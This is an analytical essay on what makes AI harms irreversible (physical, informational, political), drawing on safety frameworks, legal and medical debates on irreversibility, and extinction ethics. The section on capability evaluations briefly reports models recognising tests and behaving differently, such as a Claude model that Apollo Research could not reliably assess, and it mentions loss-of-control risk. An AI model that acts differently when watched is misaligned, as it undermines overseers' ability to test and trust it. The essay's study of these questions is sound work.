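# Physical, informational and political irreversibility in AI harms

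## The question and the three kinds of irreversibility

An irreversible harm is one that nobody can undo, or that nobody will manage to undo in practice. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) for safety cannot test a new model equally hard for every danger, so several companies and governments look first for damage that cannot be repaired. But writers on AI use "irreversible" for things as different as mass death, computer files that thousands of strangers have downloaded, and governments that nobody can remove any more. A tester who most fears mass death will run different tests from one who most fears a permanent dictatorship.

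### Capability evaluations and risk domains

The models are general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can write software, answer biology questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A capability evaluation tests whether such a model can do, or help someone do, a specified dangerous thing. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes an example in which specialists wrote tests covering each stage of making a biological weapon, including troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The tests measure how much useful information the model supplies and how well it works with relevant tools. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because an attacker may find a way past the refusals, and gives that version the best supporting software available. The company still treats the result as a lower bound, since somebody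 may later find a way to get better performance from the model.

Some of these tests take far more resources than others. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its policy covers before release, and sets in advance the scores that count as a warning. If its internal safety group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which can involve experts acting as attackers, assessments by outside organisations, or studies in a biology laboratory. Developers release models too often to do all of that for every danger each time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, has a section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure.

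Tests also become less useful over time. Once models reach the top of a test's scale, the test no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones, and somebody has to build a harder test. Some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the testing organisation Apollo Research examined a Claude model for signs of hidden bad intentions. The model remarked so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence either way.

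A general-purpose model has no single defined use, so its developer has to anticipate and rank risks across a very wide field, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) points out. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) The engineers of a nuclear power station, by contrast, can work through the ways its one use might fail. Each danger from a model needs its own specialists and its own account of how an attacker or a malfunctioning model would get from an ability to a disaster, so developers organise their tests around areas of possible harm, called risk domains. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic tested three under its main safety policy: chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, the tendency of a model to act against what people intend.

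Developers also set priorities within a domain. OpenAI treats biological and chemical weapons as one category but prioritizes the biological tests, because it judges that a biological attack could do more harm, and uses their results as the indicator for both. This approach could miss the chemical risk from a model that is capable in chemistry but not in biology. OpenAI accepts that risk in exchange for better tests where it expects the worst outcome, and every developer with a finite budget makes similar trade-offs.

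### Frontier safety frameworks

A developer sets out its main choices in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for in frontier models (the most capable of their time) and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The commitments are typically conditional. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, the developer will add safeguards before release, guard the model more closely against theft and monitor its use. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at its "High" level, and during development for a model at its "Critical" level. It also commits to halting development of a "Critical" model until it has specified the required safeguards.

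The documents are recent. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a "voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks", in September 2023, and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Sixteen developers promised to write frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve published or updated one during 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence that more than thirty countries and international organisations helped to guide. The thresholds have begun to matter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level for cyberattack. Two months later, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the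 AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, described risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", which means that a test just before release may come too late for some of them.

The frameworks' omissions matter as much here as their contents. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattack, and on AI that acts or improves itself without human direction. A minority add large-scale unlawful discrimination or the sexual exploitation of children. Bengio and colleagues note in the safety report that unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without the subject's consent get less emphasis, although such images are already a common harm.

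Lists of AI risks can differ even within one company. OpenAI's 2025 policy tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, a situation in which humans can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Irreversibility is a common reason for including a risk on such a list.

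### Why irreversibility is a criterion

Suppose a model writes faulty accounting software. Customers complain, the developer fixes the fault in the next version, and money can make good most of the loss. The developer also learns what its tests missed. It may learn the same from a harm that nobody can repair, but only after the full loss has occurred, so it has to find the dangerous ability before anyone uses it. The Frontier Model Forum uses this reasoning when it lists "Velocity and Irreversibility" among the four features of a risk that belongs in a framework. Such harms tend to arrive without adequate warning, so they call for prevention and for tests that look ahead to abilities models do not have yet. OpenAI has a similar criterion, that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". Governments had already adopted the idea in environmental law. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed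 that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

The argument is sound but limited. It depends on knowing which harms nobody can repair, and at least three kinds of harm could fit that description.

### Three kinds

Physical irreversibility is the lasting loss of lives, species or physical systems. The standard example in AI safety is an engineered disease. OpenAI justifies its Critical threshold in biology on the grounds that a new agent with high mortality and easy transmission could cause "millions of deaths", with few defences available to society. A vaccine might end the epidemic, and the economy might recover within a few years, but the deaths would be irreversible in principle, meaning that, as far as anyone knows, no amount of resources could ever undo them.

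Informational irreversibility occurs when knowledge, data or software spreads to so many holders that nobody can take it back. For example, someone might post a reliable method for making a weapon, and within a week people in fifty countries might have saved a copy. Reversing the spread would require all of them to delete the file and forget its contents, but in practice nobody could find them all, let alone persuade or compel them.

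AI models can also spread in this way. A developer may publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model. Websites can take the files down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still get a copy that someone else has stored. For this reason Bengio and colleagues call the release of weights "irreversible" without qualification, and a committee of the British House of Commons uses the word similarly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) has a section on stronger safeguards for "irreversible release". The word applies even if nobody has died. A published weapon method does its damage later, if someone uses it, and a published model may do a great deal of good in the meantime.

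A change in who holds power, or in what institutions rely on, is politically irreversible when the people it harms lack the means to undo it. For example, a government could use AI to read its citizens' messages, identify organisers before they organise anything, and do the work of the officials and soldiers whose refusal to obey could once have brought it down. Its opponents might then have no way to remove it, even if they were a large majority. Here too, reversal is possible in theory, because the rulers could resign or fall out among themselves, or a foreign power could intervene. The definition also covers institutions, such as hospitals or ministries, that come to depend on an AI system so heavily that switching it off would do serious harm.

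Physical harms of this kind are irreversible in principle, while informational and political ones are usually irreversible only in practice. A harm that could in principle be reversed can still be worse than one that could not. A dictatorship that lasts two hundred years, for example, may do more harm than a single death. One kind of irreversible harm can also lead to another, since a copied weapon method may lead to an epidemic, and a government that cannot be removed may kill its opponents.

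### What "practically irreversible" means

Two of the three kinds therefore rest on the idea of practical irreversibility, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, offer a definition to start from. They wanted to make sense of the claim that AI will "transform" society, and they looked at earlier technologies for what the great changes had in common. They begin with an older account of irreversible change, by Verbruggen, which has three conditions:

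- its effects last a long time;
- revoking it is impossible or extremely costly;
- it creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent.

Since it is very hard to be sure that a change is irreversible even in theory, they propose a more modest test. A change in society is practically irreversible if, by the time it has come about, nobody can reverse it "given the will, knowledge, and resources of any motivated group". A change can meet this test even if someone might invent a remedy a century later.

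Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's two main examples are electricity and nuclear weapons. People could in theory give up electricity, but hospitals and trade depend on it so completely that trying would very probably cause a catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons changed what great powers could expect from a war with one another, and that change has lasted. Both examples have counterparts in AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought widespread AI surveillance might irreversibly alter the power of authoritarian governments to suppress dissent, though they expected this to depend more on politics than on technology.

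The definition needs some additions before it can guide testing. It covers good changes as well as bad ones, so electricity qualifies, and it ignores the size of the effect. The same authors describe the QWERTY keyboard as "locked in", meaning that the arrangement sustains itself and alternatives become ever harder to reach. The layout dates from 1878, and typists still use it although better ones exist. Harm this minor would not justify spending a testing budget to prevent it, so testers need to measure severity as well as permanence. OpenAI, for example, sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

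A less obvious difficulty is that the definition concerns the course of a whole society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave racial and gender bias in AI systems out of their scheme because a century of progress suggests that societies can reverse such bias to a significant degree. That may be right about societies, but it does not help a person whom a biased system has harmed for life. Mass death raises the same problem on a larger scale. A country might lose a million people to an epidemic and, twenty years later, be much as it would have been without it. The change in that society might not count as practically irreversible, although each death plainly does under Verbruggen's third condition, the destruction of something without an equivalent. The definition fits the informational and political kinds of irreversibility well and the physical kind, which most people think of first, rather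 badly.

This matters for which dangers developers test for first. Nearly every company ranks an engineered epidemic high on its list. Surveillance that could keep a government in power permanently ranks low or does not appear, even though irreversibility is supposed to be one of the reasons for listing a danger at all. Which kind of irreversibility should set testing priorities: physical, informational or political?

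## What "irreversible" means: cannot, will not, or too costly to undo

Comparing physical, informational and political irreversibility requires a single meaning for the word, but even scientists who rely on it often don't define it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of the idea. About three-quarters contained no definition, and nearly a fifth gave no clear timescale. A writer who calls a change irreversible may mean that nobody can undo it, that nobody will, or that undoing it would cost too much, and each claim needs different evidence.

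### The triviality problem

Taken literally, every act is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that "all losses are irreversible, simply because time is linear." Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can never get the afternoon back, and a couple who divorce will still have been married. This sense of the word therefore doesn't help in deciding which acts to be careful about.

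Sunstein traces the trouble with defining irreversibility to how people describe an act. It will always be true that a government built a certain highway in a certain month, but a later government can undo the resulting condition by tearing up the highway and sowing grass. A usable definition has to concern conditions that someone might restore, not past events.

Anyone who calls a harm irreversible also has to specify what sort of condition they mean. The philosopher Neil Manson's *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word in writing about the environment. It identifies what each sense applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. In thermodynamics, heat that leaks from a cup of tea into a cold room does not flow back by itself, whether or not anyone considers that a loss. Doctors use the word for the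 loss of a bodily function that treatment cannot restore. Economists use it for money that an investor cannot recover, such as spending on advertising or part of the price of an office computer, which resells for much less than it cost. An argument that switches between these senses can go badly wrong. For example, the tea's cooling is irreversible in the thermodynamic sense, even though the tea can easily be reheated.

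### Five things to fix

A claim that a change is irreversible is incomplete unless it specifies who would have to restore what state, how closely the result must match the original, and within what cost and time. The change is irreversible for that party if they cannot restore the state that closely within those limits.

Suppose an intruder wipes the records of 300,000 patients from a hospital's computers on a Monday morning, and the hospital's backup fails. Whether the loss is irreversible depends first on what the hospital wants to restore. Technicians can have a working database running by the evening, though it will be empty. The hospital can gather much of the information again, because family doctors, laboratories and pharmacies hold copies of their own letters and results. But nobody can make the operations missed that Monday happen on time.

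Whether a loss can be reversed, and how easily, also depends on who is trying to reverse it. A specialist firm may be able to read disks that the hospital's technicians could not. An intruder who copied the files before wiping them could undo most of the damage in an hour by sending them back.

A loss can also be irreversible because undoing it costs too much. If a specialist firm charges £20 million to reverse a hospital's loss and the hospital can raise only £2 million, the hospital cannot undo the loss, but the health ministry can. Sunstein suggests that there may be no clear line between the reversible and the irreversible, only a range of costs, and notes that people can restore even lost forests at a price. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to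 preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end.

Rebuilding the records might take nine months. That would be a nuisance for a researcher who needs them for a study in five years, but far too late for a patient who has surgery on Tuesday and whose file contained a warning about an allergy to the anaesthetic. Time horizons differ much more in environmental science. Buhr and colleagues describe two influential studies of climate tipping points that separate a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The loss of an ice sheet that needed 3,000 years to regrow would be irreversible over the political horizon but reversible over the 10,000-year one.

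Finally, the hospital might recover 97 per cent of what it lost. That is enough to run its clinics, but it doesn't help a patient whose only early scan of a tumour was in the other 3 per cent, because nobody can retake that scan. Verbruggen defines reversibility by function, as the ability to keep a system working and to get it working again. By that standard the hospital has reversed its loss, even though the patient still needs the original scan. In Verbruggen's account, the quality of a substitute depends partly on how much weight people give to strict identity with the original.

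A harm is practically irreversible if a particular party cannot undo it within a given budget and deadline, and irreversible in principle if no one could undo it with any amount of money or time. Anyone making either claim has to say which state counts as restored and how close to that state is close enough.

### Cannot and will not: the dispute over death

Doctors and philosophers have argued for decades about whether "nobody will reverse it" can stand in for "nobody can", because some organ transplants depend on the answer. The dead donor rule forbids surgeons to take vital organs from anyone who is still alive. American law has followed the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1980 model statute under which a person is dead after the "irreversible cessation" of circulation and breathing, or of all functions of the entire brain. Delmonico (2010), in *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ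 Donation*, reported that all fifty states followed it.

In one form of organ donation, doctors withdraw life support from a patient whose treatment they consider futile. After the patient's circulation stops, they wait, typically two to five minutes, and then declare death. Surgeons begin removing the organs at once because they are deteriorating. Resuscitation might sometimes have restarted the circulation during the wait, but nobody attempts it because the patient or the family has decided against it. Has the circulation stopped irreversibly?

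In *The reversibility of death* (1992), the philosopher David Cole argued that the requirement that death be irreversible is ambiguous, and that irreversibility is not part of the ordinary concept of death. Doctors can be certain that a loss is irreversible in a weak sense, but they are free of any duty to resuscitate when it is irreversible in a strong sense, because the patient is then beyond help. Cole argued that recent medical definitions were attempts to combine the certainty of the weak sense with the freedom from duty of the strong one. In *Statutory definitions of death* (1993), he examined a Pittsburgh protocol under which doctors pronounced death even though a treatment they were deliberately withholding might well have reversed the patient's condition. Cole concluded that the protocol was open to legal but not moral objection, and that the fault lay in the legal definition.

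Lamb (1992), in *Reversibility and death*, replied that medicine is right to treat death as irreversible and that ordinary usage agrees. Tom Tomlinson made a sharper reply in 1993, summarised in Fortunato (2013), *"Irreversibility" and the Modern Understanding of Death*. Cole had said that people die when their life processes cease. Tomlinson argued that if Cole meant that the processes cease irreversibly, Cole had readmitted the condition that the argument was supposed to remove. If Cole did not mean that, every patient whom an ambulance crew revives after a cardiac arrest has come back from the dead. Tomlinson also objected that Cole gave great moral weight to "sheer logical possibility". Somebody can always imagine a future cure, so if that were enough to make a condition reversible, nothing would count as irreversible and the word would be useless.

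The neurologist James Bernat distinguished the two claims most clearly. As Delmonico reports it, a loss of function is irreversible if no known technology can restore the function. It is permanent if the function will not return by itself and doctors will not restore it because they have decided not to attempt resuscitation. A loss can therefore be permanent without being irreversible, though every irreversible loss is permanent. Bernat accepts that the donor's loss of circulation is at first only permanent, but he defends the practice, arguing that the loss quickly and inevitably becomes irreversible.

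In *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* (2011), Joffe, Carcillo and colleagues, a group of doctors who wanted a moratorium on such donations, use a case from the philosopher Don Marquis to argue that permanent loss of circulation is not enough for death. Joe has a heart attack and his circulation stops. Fred, a doctor beside him, could save him but does nothing, because Joe is a rival. Joe's circulation never returns, so the loss was permanent from the start. If permanence were enough for death, Joe was dead as soon as he collapsed and Fred did nothing wrong, since nobody has a duty to resuscitate a corpse. They also ask whether a drowning man is already dead because no one will swim out to him.

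These objections succeed because death is a state of a body, and two bodies in the same physical condition cannot differ in whether they are dead merely because their doctors have different plans. den Hartogh (2019), in *When are you dead enough to be a donor?*, accepts this but still defends the transplants by changing which state would have to return. On this view, a person is dead after irreversibly losing the capacities for consciousness and unaided breathing. A ventilator might get the donor's lungs and circulation going again, but that would not restore unaided breathing unless the donor could later manage without the machine. Whether the patient's loss counts as irreversible therefore depends on which function would have to return.

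den Hartogh also separates irreversibility from certainty. A loss is irreversible, in den Hartogh's definition, if reversing it would be incompatible with the laws of nature, given the patient's real condition and the technology that actually exists. This is a claim about the facts, so someone can consistently say that a loss is irreversible and admit to being less than sure of it. How sure doctors need to be is a separate question, which depends on what a mistake would cost.

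Confident claims that something cannot come back can rest on very few observations, and the evidence in this case was weaker than many doctors supposed. Official statements repeatedly said that no heart had ever restarted by itself more than 65 seconds after circulation stopped. Joffe and colleagues checked the five studies behind that figure, the oldest from 1912, and found only five patients whose monitoring had clearly continued for more than two minutes. One of the studies described a patient whose heart had resumed beating after two and a half minutes. Den Hartogh cites a later review in which the most reliably recorded restarts came up to seven minutes after doctors stopped resuscitation, though none of those followed a planned withdrawal of life support.

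If the definition depends on existing technology, one of two people in identical physical states may count as alive and the other as dead because of what equipment is nearby. *The problematic role of 'irreversibility' in the definition of death* explores this odd result. Gligorov, in *Is Death Irreversible?*, nevertheless holds that irreversibility should refer to what people can currently reverse. This is awkward for death, which ought not to depend on the distance to a hospital, but it is not a problem for wiped records or a change of government. A rich country may be able to rebuild a database that a poor one cannot, and the loss can reasonably be called irreversible for the poor country.

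The medical debate therefore carries over to AI harms only in part. Joe's case shows that people who could undo a harm may not use their own refusal as an excuse. The hospital's intruder could hardly claim that the loss was irreversible while keeping a copy of the files. But the hospital cannot find the intruder, so the refusal prevents recovery as much as a broken disk would. Similarly, a dictator could resign tomorrow but will not, so the dictator's subjects may be unable to get their country back. A definition that specifies who would undo the harm can classify the same harm as reversible for one party and irreversible for another.

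Unwillingness to undo a harm should count towards practical irreversibility only when the harmed people cannot persuade, replace or compel whoever is unwilling. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed a test with a similar effect, in which a group is motivated to reverse the change. A harm that people could repair next year, but have not got round to repairing, is not irreversible under that test.

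### Lost options and lost originals

A harm that nobody can undo deserves more precaution than a reversible harm of the same size, partly because it lasts longer and so does more damage in total. Sunstein thinks two further ideas lie behind the concern about irreversibility, one from economics and one from ethics.

The economic idea is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Sunstein takes it from a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined a government deciding whether to let a company clear-cut a virgin redwood forest. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose logging is worth 100, this year or next. Preserving the forest will turn out to be worth either 160 or 20, with equal probability, and the government will learn which in a year. Preservation is worth 90 on average, so a government that had to make a final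 choice now would log. But if it waits, it can preserve the forest in the good case, for 160, and log in the bad case, for 100, which averages 130. Logging today gives up 30 on average, so the government should be willing to pay up to that much to delay the decision. If the company could restore the forest instantly and at no cost, the government would have no reason to wait, because it could log now and change its mind later.

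Fisher later set out when such a premium applies. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must have some chance of shrinking over time, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. All three conditions can hold for an AI developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The developer knows little about what strangers will do with them and may know more in six months. If it waits, it can still publish later, but it cannot retract the weights once they are published.

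Option value does not always favour caution, because precautions can be irreversible too. A country that builds nuclear power stations to slow climate change cannot recover the money, and it takes on risks from nuclear power that may also be irreversible. Sunstein writes that regulators are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and have to estimate the likelihood and size of the losses on every side. Flexibility can also be a disadvantage. A constitution deliberately takes certain choices away from later governments, and Sunstein notes that societies may give up a lot for that kind of commitment. Rules that protect a ruler from being voted out make change harder, but so do rules that protect voters from abuses of power, so anyone who worries about entrenched power has to distinguish between the two.

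In the ethical sense, a loss is irreversible when nothing can substitute for what was lost. When people call the loss of a species irreversible, they mean partly that neither money nor another animal could replace it. Economists' measures of cost miss this if they put every good on a single scale. Sunstein adds that a unique thing is not infinitely valuable. Parents regard their children as irreplaceable but don't take every possible precaution for them.

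Option value and irreplaceability do not always occur together. Suppose doctors know exactly how many people a medicine will kill each year and expect to learn nothing more. Waiting for information then has no value, but each death is still the loss of someone irreplaceable. A company that invests in a specialised factory loses an option, because it cannot get the money back if demand collapses, but nothing irreplaceable is lost. Regulators can at least try to calculate a premium for option value. Sunstein concedes that the absence of a substitute does not imply any particular policy and only guards against treating certain losses as ordinary. For AI testing, the argument from option value is strongest where dangers are poorly understood and evidence is arriving quickly, while the argument from irreplaceability is strongest where people will die, however well the danger is understood.

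### Stopping, undoing, repairing and compensating

The title of Verbruggen's article pairs revocability with reversibility, which are easy to confuse. People revoke a decision but reverse its effects, and they can often do one without the other. A government that has allowed power stations to burn coal can withdraw the permits, but the carbon dioxide already emitted stays in the air. Because some greenhouse gases persist for centuries, their concentration can keep rising even while annual emissions fall.

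People may also be reluctant to reverse a decision even when they have the power to do so. In a 1989 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, considered whether a court should halt a development in an unspoiled area until officials had properly studied its environmental effects. Officials could in theory complete the study afterwards and cancel the project if the findings were bad. Breyer doubted that they would, and wrote of a "psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". A promise to withdraw an AI system if it causes trouble deserves the same doubt, particularly when the people who installed it would also have to withdraw it.

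Withdrawing an AI system promptly prevents further harm but does not undo the harm already done. Suppose a government uses an AI model to decide housing benefit claims, and the model wrongly refuses 10,000 of them. Officials can switch it off the day they notice, but to help the people already refused, they have to decide those claims again and pay the arrears. For a family that had savings to live on, this comes close to undoing the harm.

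Another family has lost its flat in the meantime, and somebody else now lives there. Officials can repair that harm by finding the family an equivalent flat, which would serve the same function as the old one. How well this works depends on what the family valued about the old one. The philosopher Robert Goodin has made the same point about a wild river, arguing that an artificial watercourse might carry the same water and still be an inadequate substitute for people who cared about the river's origins and history.

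The officials cannot give back the months that the family's children spent in a hostel, so they can offer only compensation. Courts have long recognised that compensation is sometimes inadequate. In 1987 the US Supreme Court observed that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages", though Sunstein notes that it did not explain why. His later paper *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) extends the idea of irreparable loss to cases where steps towards restoring the earlier state are possible but not enough, or where outsiders can never know whether they are enough.

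*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) sorts harms into more than 66 types and treats reversibility and duration as distinct attributes, each of which changes how serious a harm is. Nobody can undo an hour of torture, while an unjust law may last fifty years and then be repealed by a single vote, although repeal does not undo the harm the law has already done.

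A harm is irremediable when no feasible measure would repair it or stop it from unfolding. A harm can be irreversible without being irremediable. The first death in an epidemic is irreversible, but the epidemic is not irremediable as long as quarantine or a vaccine could still halt the spread.

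## Physical irreversibility: deaths, extinction and collapse

Death is the clearest case of a harm that is irreversible in principle, although doctors and philosophers dispute exactly when a dying patient becomes dead. It also shows why irreversibility alone is not enough to rank dangers, because someone who dies in a car crash is as permanently dead as someone who dies in a pandemic. A developer that considered only irreversibility would have to worry as much about a navigation app that directs one driver off a cliff as about a model that helps someone build a weapon.

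The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, rates the seriousness of a risk by its probability, severity and scope. Severity is how badly the people affected would suffer, and its highest grade, "crushing", includes death. Scope is how many people and generations the harm would reach. On this scale a fatal crash and a deadly pandemic are equally severe but differ in scope. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm counts the dead and gravely injured, so it mostly measures scope. Developers cannot use irreversibility alone to decide whether to set such a threshold at a hundred deaths or a hundred thousand.

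A threshold that applies to single events can also miss deaths that are spread out. A model whose bad medical advice killed one person in each of 5,000 towns would cause as many deaths as a disaster that killed 5,000 people at once, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

### Deaths, collapse and extinction

Each death is irreversible, but a population can recover from a great many deaths. Bostrom plots the world's population over the last century and finds that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust are barely visible on the curve.

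A collapse is the loss of much of a society's economic and technological ability, and it may be reversible. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why people would not rebuild. One possible explanation is that industrial societies have already used up the coal and ore that were easiest to mine, though survivors could salvage a lot of refined metal from the ruins. Bostrom also considers an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, which would need an unusual cause that brought down civilisation each time people rebuilt it but never killed everyone.

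Human extinction rules out recovery because nobody would be left to attempt it. Another intelligent species might evolve during the billion or so years that the Earth may stay habitable, but Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and even less likely if the great apes died out with us.

Bostrom groups extinction with some outcomes that people would survive. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or to ruin most of its chances of a good future permanently. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord's book *The precipice* (2020) sorts such catastrophes by the kind of world they would make permanent: one without humans, one without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, which belongs under political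 irreversibility.

Both definitions depend on permanence, and fifty years after a collapse, survivors could not be sure whether civilization would ever recover. If their descendants rebuilt it after 2,000 years, the collapse would not have been an existential catastrophe, but it would have been practically irreversible for the roughly eighty generations who lived and died in the meantime.

People who discuss AI often conflate these levels. Researchers give their estimates of disaster as "p(doom)", but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some of them mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two researchers who both say 10 per cent may therefore disagree about whether anyone would be left to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction, irreversible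 collapse and permanent disempowerment, and count whether people keep the capacity to recover among the factors that determine severity. On that view, assessing an AI danger involves considering food stocks and seed banks as well as the model's abilities.

### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument that extinction is uniquely bad comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit believed most people would see a greater difference between the first two than between the last two. The number of deaths supports them. In a population of eight billion, the 99 per cent war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and extinction would kill only 80 million more.

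Parfit thought the step to extinction was "very much greater". Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so extinction might destroy almost all of civilised history. He expected classical utilitarians to agree because extinction would prevent the happiness of future people. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would agree because of the loss of future science, art and moral progress.

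Bostrom quantifies the utilitarian version of the argument. If Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, and each lives about a century, the future could hold 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Taken literally, this would put even a tiny chance of extinction ahead of almost any smaller disaster. But no capability evaluation can detect a change of one in a hundred million in the probability of extinction, so a developer who followed the argument would have to rank tests by guesswork.

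Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover. If they never did, that war would also destroy most of the future that Parfit valued, and the difference between it and extinction would be smaller. The argument also assumes that it is bad if future people never exist, whether or not it is bad for them. In a later, unfinished essay, Parfit set out the principle behind the main objection: one outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one. People who are never born do not exist to be worse off. Someone who accepts this principle can still call a war that kills everyone a terrible crime against eight billion people, but has no reason to think it vastly worse than a war that kills nearly all of them.

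Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked British and American participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Other groups answered altered versions of the question. The table gives the share who thought the step from 80 per cent dying to extinction was bigger than the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dying, among those who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

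| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survival would lead to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. Their results mostly support this, although the American result for childlessness was not statistically significant. Reminding participants of those consequences persuaded many of them, but half the British group and most of the Americans remained unpersuaded, so inattention cannot be the whole explanation.

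The way a question is asked also affects how highly people prioritise preventing extinction. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of one American group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another group ranked it against seven other aims, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Reducing car crashes came last, below education, even though crashes cause irreversible deaths every day and a later government can improve a bad school.

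### De-extinction

The American firm Colossal Biosciences is trying to reverse extinction, a standard example of an irreversible event. On 1 December 2026 it announced two more "dire wolf" pups, bringing its pack to five, according to Cyprus Mail's *De-extinction company announces birth of two more dire wolves* (2026). Dire wolves died out roughly 9,500 years ago. Lapointe (2026) explains in *Colossal Biosciences Unveils 2 New Dire Wolf Pups* that scientists recovered DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull, and used it to guide 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells. They cloned embryos from the edited cells and implanted them in dogs.

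The pups are grey wolves with some of the dire wolf's traits, such as its size and thick white coat, and scientists dispute whether they should be called dire wolves. The answer depends on which state the company is supposed to restore, and how closely. The pups might satisfy someone who wanted a large white predator, but they would not satisfy someone who wanted the lost species back, because nearly all their genes come from grey wolves. Colossal plans to get genetic variety by making the same kind of edits in cells from many unrelated donors, not by recovering the old population's variety.

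Colossal's other projects have further to go. The company announced its plan for a woolly mammoth in 2021 and aimed for a pregnancy by 2027, but now expects to produce the animal in the 2030s (Kluger, 2026, *The Woolly Mammoth's Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected*). So few samples of dodo DNA survive that the company is using AI to help fill the gaps (Kluger, 2026, *AI Is Helping Bring Back the Dodo*). A good guess at a missing gene may produce a viable bird, but it can't show what the original gene was.

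Extinction therefore remains irreversible as far as anyone knows, though future biologists may be able to recover more of a species if someone has frozen its living cells. Human extinction would be harder to reverse, because frozen human cells would be useless unless someone or something were left to use them.

### The RAND study of human extinction

In 2025, a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. It did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and it did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

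Nuclear war probably would not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland.

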